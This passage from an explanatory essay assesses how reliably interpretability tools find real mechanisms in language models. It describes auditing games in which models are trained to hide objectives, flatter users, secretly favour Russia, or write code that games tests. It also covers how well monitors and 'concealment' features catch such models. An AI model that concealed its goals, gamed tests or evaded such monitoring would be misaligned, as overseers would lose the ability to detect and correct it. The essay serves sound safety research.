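The search for depression genes has since become much larger. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) combined data on 688,808 people with depression and over four million without it. One of its analyses covered 18,737 genes, and the strongest evidence was for DRD2, a dopamine receptor gene that had been one of the 18 candidates. The biologists who chose DRD2 seem to have been right, but the small studies could not have distinguished it from the other 17.

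Even a well-replicated association shows only that something in that part of the genome is correlated with the disease, not which gene is responsible or how. The 2025 study used several methods to link its associations to genes, and the methods mostly identified different genes. No gene met the study's strict standard in both the analysis of gene activity and the analysis of protein levels.

### Bumps at the Large Hadron Collider

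Particle physicists often look for a new particle by plotting how many collisions they recorded at each energy. A new particle would appear as a bump above the smooth background of known processes. Random variation also produces bumps, and the more places physicists look, the more likely they are to find one. They call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. If the chance of a random bump at one given place is p, the chance of finding at least one among N independent places is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about Np when Np is small.

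By convention, physicists claim a discovery only when an excess reaches five standard deviations ("five sigma"). Random variation produces an excess that large at a given place about once in 3.5 million tries. The strict standard allows for unnoticed measurement errors and for the look-elsewhere effect, in which searching many places makes a large chance excess more likely. Many teams also use *blind analysis*, hiding the data in which a signal might appear until they have settled how to select collisions and estimate the background. This prevents them from adjusting the analysis to favour a bump they have seen, without requiring them to predict one.

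Mättig (2022), in *Classifying exploratory experimentation*, describes a case from the end of 2015. ATLAS and CMS, two separate experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, both saw a small excess of photon pairs at an energy of 750 GeV (a unit physicists also use for mass). No existing theory had predicted it. In its published analysis, the ATLAS team put the excess at 3.9 sigma for that particular mass, meaning that chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about 1 time in 20,000. When the team allowed for all the masses and widths it had searched, the figure fell to 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 56.

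Theorists wrote hundreds of papers on what the particle might be. The experimenters said the excess could well be chance and waited. By the middle of 2016 they had four times as much data, and the excess was gone. The original evidence was weak, and neither the agreement between the two experiments nor the many available explanations made up for that.

Physicists must also decide what to record. Karaca (2016), in *A case study in experimental exploration*, describes how ATLAS did this in its early years. The detector produced about 40 million collision events a second, but the experiment could store only about 200 of them and permanently lost the rest. Physicists might have thrown away evidence of something unexpected if they had kept only the collisions they expected from existing theories. They therefore added general criteria, such as keeping collisions that seemed to be missing a lot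 of energy. They also kept a small share of the low-energy collisions, which were too common to store in full.

Karaca calls a procedure exploratory if it widens the range of results an experiment could produce. By this definition, the same experiment can both test a theory and explore. The ATLAS experiment did both, and relied heavily on theory for each.

A search that finds nothing is also informative when physicists know what their detector can detect. Mättig explains that when physicists report not observing a process, they mean that it happens at most at a certain rate, which depends on the experiment's sensitivity. A less sensitive search gives a weaker limit.

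### Drug regulators treat benefits and harms differently

The genetics working group thought its requirement for replication might be relaxed for findings about a treatment's harmful effects, because trying to replicate them could be unethical. Drug regulators make a similar distinction.

A drug that fails in a trial overall may still seem to help one group of patients. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline that US and European regulators use, treats most subgroup analyses as exploratory, and regulators are unlikely to accept a conclusion that rests on them alone. The PRAISE trial, which tested the blood-pressure drug amlodipine in patients with severe heart failure, shows why. It found no clear benefit overall, but among patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries, deaths were 46 percent lower with the drug. A second trial, on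 about 1,650 patients of this kind, found no reduction in deaths.

Under the guideline, missing a harmful side effect is usually more worrying than raising a false alarm. US Food and Drug Administration rules require a company to add a warning to its drug's label as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard, even without definite proof. In 1999, US health officials recommended suspending use of a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, and later studies confirmed the link.

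The 15 reports were an exploratory finding, and they justified a pause in vaccination long before they could justify a precise claim about the risk. A pause is easier to reverse than an injury, though it can also do harm, since rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year at the time, mostly in poor countries.

### Four conditions, and how far interpretability meets them

Genetics and particle physics let a broad search support a belief as well, and they share four conditions:

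| Condition | Genome-wide studies | Particle searches |
|---|---|---|
| A defined search space | The common variants in the genome | A stated range of energies and types of collision |
| A known error rate over the whole search | The threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Significance corrected for looking elsewhere |
| An independent sample | A second group of people | New collisions, often in a second detector |
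| A measurement whose meaning is settled | Laboratories can read the same variant with different technologies | Physicists calibrate detectors on known particles |

Interpretability partly meets the first condition. An SAE has a fixed list of features, so researchers can say exactly what they searched. But nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's list the way geneticists can check their list of variants against the genome. An NLA has no fixed list, because its output could mention almost anything.

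Researchers could often meet the second condition but don't always try. When they screen features on labelled transcripts, they can shuffle the labels, repeat the screen many times and count how many features pass by chance. Geneticists use this method, called permutation testing, when they test many traits at once. It would not work for the reading of the concealment feature, because that reading followed no fixed rule. Brain-imaging researchers also had to learn to correct for the size of their searches, after a scan of a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity.

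An independent sample is the easiest condition to meet, since a language model can generate thousands of new transcripts in a day, whereas geneticists needed years and many institutions to collect their second samples. But the new transcripts must not share the flaws of the old ones, and they should come from the model the claim is about. Geneticists can't assume that an association found in Europeans holds in East Asians, but they don't treat it as refuted if it doesn't. Similarly, a finding from an early version of a model may not hold in the released one, but that wouldn't refute it for the early version.

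Interpretability falls furthest short on the fourth condition. When a GWAS finds that a variant is more common in people with depression, everyone agrees on what it means to carry the variant, and a second laboratory can check who carries it. The definition of depression is less settled, but researchers can test how much it matters. The 2025 study compared diagnoses from interviews, health records, questionnaires and people's own reports, and found evidence that the definition made a difference at only one of 570 locations.

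A feature's activation is also a definite number that anyone with the model and the SAE can reproduce, but the feature's label is open to doubt. Like the planned test on 200 transcripts, even a perfect screen would show only that a feature predicts hiding. A larger sample would make that association more certain without adding support for the label, just as a larger GWAS does not by itself identify the gene responsible.

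Geneticists limited their claims to associations between variants and diseases, and treated the biological explanation as further work. Interpretability researchers could do the same, reporting that feature 40,312 predicts hidden changes in coding transcripts and stating how often it is wrong. That would be enough for a monitor, but a claim that the model *knew* it was hiding something also requires the feature's label to be right. Plausibility is a poor guide to whether it is. The serotonin theory of depression genes was plausible, but larger studies did not support it.

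## How often do tools report something that is not there?

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold.

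Every major software package already included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. Bennett and colleagues found them in 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in one leading journal in 2008, and in only 9 of 42 posters at a conference session.

The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first came out in December 2025, uses the name "dead salmon" for a particular kind of false finding. Researchers run a full analysis on a system that they know lacks the relevant mechanism, and still get an explanation. The paper's first example is BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then looked for sentiment in two ways:

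- They took the main directions in which the activations varied at each layer and tested each one for a correlation with the labels. Some had p < 0.05.
- They trained a probe on the activations. It predicted the labels of sentences it had not seen better than chance.

A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, which are weak and come from a large number of tests, but not the probe's success, which isn't due to chance. Even a random network gives each word its own fixed, arbitrary vector, so a sentence containing "terrible" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but the network has not learned to compute it.

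The paper distinguishes four ways in which a finding can go wrong:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on which data or settings the researchers happened to use, or they did not correct for the size of their search.
- *Poor fit*: even the best explanation of the kind they allow does not match the network well.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations match the network equally well.
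- *Mismatch*: the researchers measured one thing and made a claim about another.

The salmon's voxels and the random network's correlations are estimation errors. The probe's success becomes a mismatch if someone takes it as evidence that the network computes sentiment. Interpretability tools have no general false-alarm rate, because how often they mislead depends on the tool, the model and especially the claim. But researchers have measured each of the four problems in particular cases.

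### Estimation error: circuits that change with the sample

A *circuit* is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that researchers think carries out some task. To find one, they estimate how much each connection affects the output, average over many examples and keep the connections that matter most. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested how stable the results are, using three small language models and three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentioned.

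They resampled the original examples with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole search on each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their connections. It was higher, about 0.79, when they generated new data sets of the same kind.

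The choice of settings could matter much more. On the task with years, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in one model, with only 3 in common. A researcher who used only one version would have no sign that the other found a different circuit.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections exactly in the smallest model, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With the fast approximation that researchers normally use, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over more examples would reduce this noise. Méloux and colleagues add that unstable results do not prove that several circuits are equally good, since some of the variation might disappear with better methods.

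### Poor fit: a stable circuit that gets most answers wrong

In one case from the same experiments, the circuits were fairly stable but explained little. Four versions of the method, applied to one model, found similar circuits for subject-verb agreement, each with an overlap of at least 0.8 with the most typical circuit. But when the researchers ran these circuits without the rest of the network, their answers differed from the full model's on 73 to 75 percent of examples.

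This may overstate the problem, because the circuits had only 21 to 25 connections and a larger one might do much better. Strictly, the fit is poor only if no circuit of the permitted kind would do well, and nobody searched them all. Still, finding nearly the same circuit repeatedly did not guarantee that it explained the behaviour.

Poor fit is the easiest of the four problems to notice if someone measures it. Researchers who study circuits often do, but a feature label in a transcript viewer usually comes with no estimate of how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for.

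### Non-identifiability: 85 perfect circuits

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In one network, 85 different circuits each performed the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. Both algorithms passed a strict test based on interventions, in a total of 159 places.

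More data of the same kind could not show which explanation was right, because all of them already fitted perfectly. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five.

These are toy networks, and the problem may be less severe in a language model. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, and language models use the same weights for many tasks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

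Feature labels can be ambiguous in a similar way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron that makes a translation into Spanish use masculine words. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron's activity fits "doctor" and "male" equally well. Only the first reading would mean that the model is biased. A sentence about a male nurse would help to separate the two readings, but more sentences about male doctors would fit both.

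### Mismatch: good scores on random networks

Researchers often judge SAE features by an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to predict where the feature is active in new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this score distinguishes a trained network from one that had learned nothing.

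The study used a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained SAEs on the original network, on copies with randomised weights, and on the network before any training. As a control, it also used a trained network in which every word received a new random vector each time it appeared. It then scored 100 features from each SAE.

In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised networks differed more in the smallest models. The labels of the random networks' features were often accurate, because a feature that is active only on one particular word is easy to describe. So a high score is good evidence that a label predicts a feature's activity, but poor evidence that the feature reflects anything the network learned.

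When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words each feature responded to, they did find that features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained networks, but not of the random ones. They therefore criticise the score without claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one. Their results also leave open whether SAEs are useful for investigating a model's behaviour.

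In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the tool instead of the network. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on real models but kept some of the SAEs' parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's output.

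One of the handicapped versions could still move its directions, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction within that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, so this version may have learned something meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment avoids this difficulty by using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. SAEs of four designs all accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, which would normally look respectable. But three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If real SAEs behave similarly, they will be least reliable for concepts that a model rarely uses, which could well include the ones safety researchers are looking for.

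### Computational nulls

The random networks in these experiments are *computational nulls*, comparison systems that lack the mechanism in question. To use one, researchers apply exactly the same method to the real network and to many copies of the null, and compare the scores. If B null networks are tested and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

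With 20 null networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

Researchers can build a null in several ways, depending on what they want to rule out:

| Null | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Could the method score this well if the labels had nothing to do with the text? |
| Randomise all the weights | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
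| Keep the word vectors and randomise the later layers | Do those layers add anything to what the word vectors already contain? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Do these particular neurons or directions matter, or would others do as well? |
| Use a partly trained version | Was the pattern there before the training that supposedly produced it? |

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes read sentiment from the trained BERT far better than random guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. The later layers did show an upward trend, so the trained network may represent sentiment in a way that this test was too weak to establish.

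A test of geographical knowledge had a more positive result. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. The word vectors explained about 45 percent of the variation before any further processing. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the model had learned something about where places are, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

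A randomised network would be a fairly weak baseline for the concealment feature. Outperforming it would show that the feature responds to something the model learned, but that could be self-deleting code rather than concealment.

### Patching: when a part does more than the whole

Many researchers trust interventions more than probes, because an intervention tests whether something inside the model affects its output. In *activation patching*, they run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and see how the answer changes. They may replace all the activations at some point in the network, or only their component along one direction.

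Replacing only part of the activations can be misleading. Suppose the activations are two numbers. The first is 0 for one input and 2 for the other, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the answer but is 0 for both inputs. Copying both numbers changes (0, 0) to (2, 0), which doesn't change the answer. But if a researcher copies only the part of the difference that lies along the diagonal, the result is (1, 1). The second number now has a value that neither input produces, so the answer changes, and the diagonal appears to carry the information.

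In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found roughly this pattern in a language model. Patching one direction worked by activating a pathway that the model was not using to tell the inputs apart, which they call a dormant pathway.

The problem is likely to be worse when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example with two numbers, the diagonal part, (1, 1), moves the answer one way and the remaining part, (1, −1), moves it back by the same amount. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

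Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in a small model that was completing film reviews. A trained direction in the last activations before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing those activations entirely. The usual training method keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they changed only the training goal, so that directions had to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models. Deeper inside the networks, directions trained in the usual way even had effects in places where replacing all the activations had no significant effect.

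Anthropic's steering experiments are less prone to this problem because Anthropic chose the directions by their labels or by comparing activations, and did not train them to have a large effect. But a large effect from steering is still not good evidence that the model uses that direction to the same extent without steering.

### A stress test for attention heads

*Attention heads* are the components that move information between different positions in a text. Researchers often say that a particular head has a particular job, such as selecting the right arithmetic operation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence for such claims:

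| Test | What the researcher does | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Switches the head off | The task depends on the head |
| Decodability | Reads the task from the head's activation | The information is available there |
| Repair | Switches the head off, then restores its activation in the same prompt | Its own activation can undo the damage |
| Transfer | Moves the activation into a prompt that asks for a different calculation | The activation carries the calculation, if it does more than the controls |

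Quirke ran these tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, switching off five attention heads seriously damaged calculations with clock times but did much less harm to other tasks. The leading head's activation contained readable information about the task, and restoring that activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from these results that the head controls which calculation the model does.

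Quirke then moved the head's activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer to the addition problem rose by 1.209, as expected if the head carried "add". But it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same calculation, so the activation had carried over something broader about the prompt. Eight heads or groups of heads in the main results passed the first three tests, but none of them transferred a calculation cleanly.

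The transfer test may be too demanding and miss some real effects. Quirke checked it with a direction already known to represent a task. Adding this direction raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke therefore concludes that some of the four kinds of evidence can occur without the others, but does not conclude that the models lack a component that selects a calculation.

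Claims about safety-related features need the same care. A "concealment" feature passes tests of decodability and necessity if it is active when a model hides something and subtracting it makes the model hide less. But it might still represent something broader, such as being in trouble with the user.

### What a second sample cannot fix

Testing a finding on fresh data is a good way to catch estimation error. In a second scan of the salmon, the same 16 voxels would probably not pass the threshold again.

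A finding can replicate on new data and still be misdescribed, because replication does not rule out non-identifiability or a mismatch. The probe trained on the random BERT should do about as well on 300 new sentences from the same source. A researcher could preregister that prediction with a sensible pass mark and succeed, even though the network has learned nothing. All 85 of the "exclusive or" circuits would also pass a test on new data.

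A different kind of test helps. For a mismatch, researchers can use a null that would also pass if the claim were wrong, or make a narrower claim. For non-identifiability, they need cases where the competing explanations predict different results.

### What interventions rule out

Interventions can lead researchers to report something that is not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Someone who only checks which parts can reproduce the output will find that A alone is enough, and so is B alone. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between them, because the two are equally simple.

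If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 similarly rules out the explanation that uses only A, so the correct account must include both. Interpretability can therefore sometimes settle such questions, but in a large network, researchers may not know which intervention would distinguish the explanations.

Steering can show that a direction affects a behaviour rather than merely correlating with it. If irrelevant directions applied at the same strength, such as Anthropic's direction for trains, have much less effect, general disruption is also an unlikely explanation. The label given to the direction could still be wrong.

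Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour cannot even identify the direction. Some changes to a model's activations have almost no effect on its output, so adding one of them to a steering direction produces another direction that works equally well. In two models, they added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. The average differences in behaviour were negligible by a common convention.

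This ambiguity is fairly mild because all the altered directions still contain the original one. More surprisingly, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that two steering vectors for sentiment had similar effects in one model although they pointed in nearly opposite directions. Different directions might really have similar effects, but the same result could also occur if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

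### Does there have to be one true explanation?

Some researchers don't think an explanation needs to be unique. Wu and colleagues took this position in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). According to Méloux and colleagues, one of the reply's arguments was that the disputed explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions, and don't need to choose between them.

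This position is reasonable for many purposes, such as building a monitor. But physicists can prove that their two formulations agree in every case, whereas interpretability researchers usually know only that two explanations agree on the examples they have tried. The explanations may disagree in new situations, such as when a model is given more power than it had in testing, and people who rely on a safety argument often care most about those situations.

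The argument also does little for claims about what a model knew or intended, because those depend on having the right label.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their purpose and report which alternatives remain, but exempts exploratory work meant only to generate hypotheses. That exemption covers someone interpreting features to decide what to test next, but it would not cover a developer who cites the same interpretation as evidence that a model is safe.

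## Do these tools help to find or explain real behaviour?

Someone who treats an exploratory finding only as a lead will test it before relying on it, but testing a wrong lead takes time and can distract an investigator from a better one. A tool is a good source of leads only if people find more with it, or find it sooner, than they would without it. Researchers have checked this both by asking investigators to find flaws planted in a model and by asking them to explain behaviour that nobody planted.

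### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. A model trained for this purpose is a *model organism*. Since the researchers know what the flaw is, they can measure how often each tool leads investigators to it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model on documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of people found the hidden objective, and SAEs were among their tools.

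Researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents so they could repeat the game. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data that didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first kind of SAE is little more than a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents, so they trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text only. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while the SAE did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA explanations that linked this to known biases of reward models.

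This is good evidence, with some qualifications, that an NLA can supply a useful lead. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well with search alone, and the NLA added nothing. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had a sensible reason and settled on the new rubric before grading all the runs, but the change favoured the kind of tool they were testing.

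### Fifty-six planted flaws

A single model organism is a poor basis for general conclusions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The method that explicitly penalised confessions worked better.

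The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the target continues raw text outside a chat), with a helper | 58.0% |
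| User sampling (the target writes the user's message), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the agent chooses how the target's answer begins), with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. None of the three most successful tools uses the target's internals.

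Tools that read or change a model's internals did best on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these targets, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On targets with the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did nearly four percentage points worse than agents that could only chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

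SAE features helped an agent discover that one of the easier targets was biased against AI regulation, but two other methods helped more. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the target, and in 8 with SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with prefilling and a helper. Someone who saw only the SAE result might conclude that looking at features had revealed something other methods would miss.

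Sheshadri and colleagues also judged each tool's output separately, without an agent. They found that a tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, for example, the agent never tried it. In other runs it followed false leads, because steering towards honesty often made targets report misalignment they didn't have. The agent could also fail to follow up a good clue. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

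A tool's performance in a demonstration, where someone already knows which outputs matter, is a poor guide to how much it will help in a real search. A more capable investigator might still make better use of the same clues.

### Why planted flaws are easier to find

Auditing games probably make tools that read a model's internals look better than they are, because the standard way of planting a flaw leaves an unusually clear trace. Researchers normally plant the flaw by *fine-tuning* a finished model (training it further) on data about one narrow topic.

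Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the difference

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

between the two activations and averaged it over the passages. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, one model had learned to love cats, and Minder and colleagues asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With the difference added, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

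An agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. The best agent without the information did so in 39 percent of cases, even with fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its training error by representing cake all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction δ with the original model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. If a flaw arises during such training, investigators probably won't find it with this method.

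Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace in these experiments. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that this does not reliably make a flaw harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the added text substantially lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

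Szablewski and colleagues gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often under each. Differences in how easily a tool found a quirk were therefore unlikely to come from how strongly the model showed it.

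The differences between training methods were still large. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly to have it, and 16.3 percent of the time in models that learned from the answers of another model with the quirk. The rate was 10.8 percent when the researchers built the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which of these methods is the closest to how a real flaw would arise. The ranking of the other methods varied with the quirk and the underlying model.

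The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which developers often don't have. The models were small and their quirks trivial, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models. But a high score on model organisms made in one way is weak evidence that a tool will find a flaw nobody planted.

### CHIVE: explaining behaviour nobody planted

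Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the tools on behaviour that models already had. Their method is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and has four steps:

1. They gave the model under study 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour in at least 30 percent of the responses to a prompt. For each case, it wrote a yes-or-no question that could decide whether any single response showed the behaviour.
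3. An agent edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured how often the behaviour now occurred. It typically ran 10 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour.
4. Separate judges scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly put the top of the range at or near 10 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it occurred in about 57 percent of responses. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, which ruled out that code as the cause. The parameter names apparently misled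 Gemma.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The false claims were plausible, because each came from a hypothesis the agent had chosen to test. They did not use the agent's explanation to decide which claims were true.

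A second AI model, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the *transcript-only baseline*, it saw the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The researchers measured performance by the chance that the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The results for 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

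| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. The tools also didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The result didn't change when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the amount of text each call covered, or when they had another AI model spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. It also didn't change when they removed their filters for vague or confounded claims. Karvonen led the development of activation oracles, and the other three researchers helped to develop NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

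The baseline was far from perfect. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader of the transcript would have had little reason to suspect that the show's position affected the choice.

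Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to predict how edits affect their own behaviour. Training on tens of thousands of claims about these effects helped a great deal, but only brought the models to about the level of Opus reading the transcript. Qwen3-8B did no better on claims about itself than another model trained on the same claims, so it did not seem to benefit from special access to its own internals.

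### What the tools left out

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, for an overall drop of about two percentage points.

The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of them, or 0.6 percent. The figure was still only 1.2 percent when they ran the NLA on every token, so poor choice of tokens was not the main problem.

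Vaguer clues were more common. At least one supporting clue appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Finding such a clue is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Most of that evidence was also visible in the transcript, and adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001.

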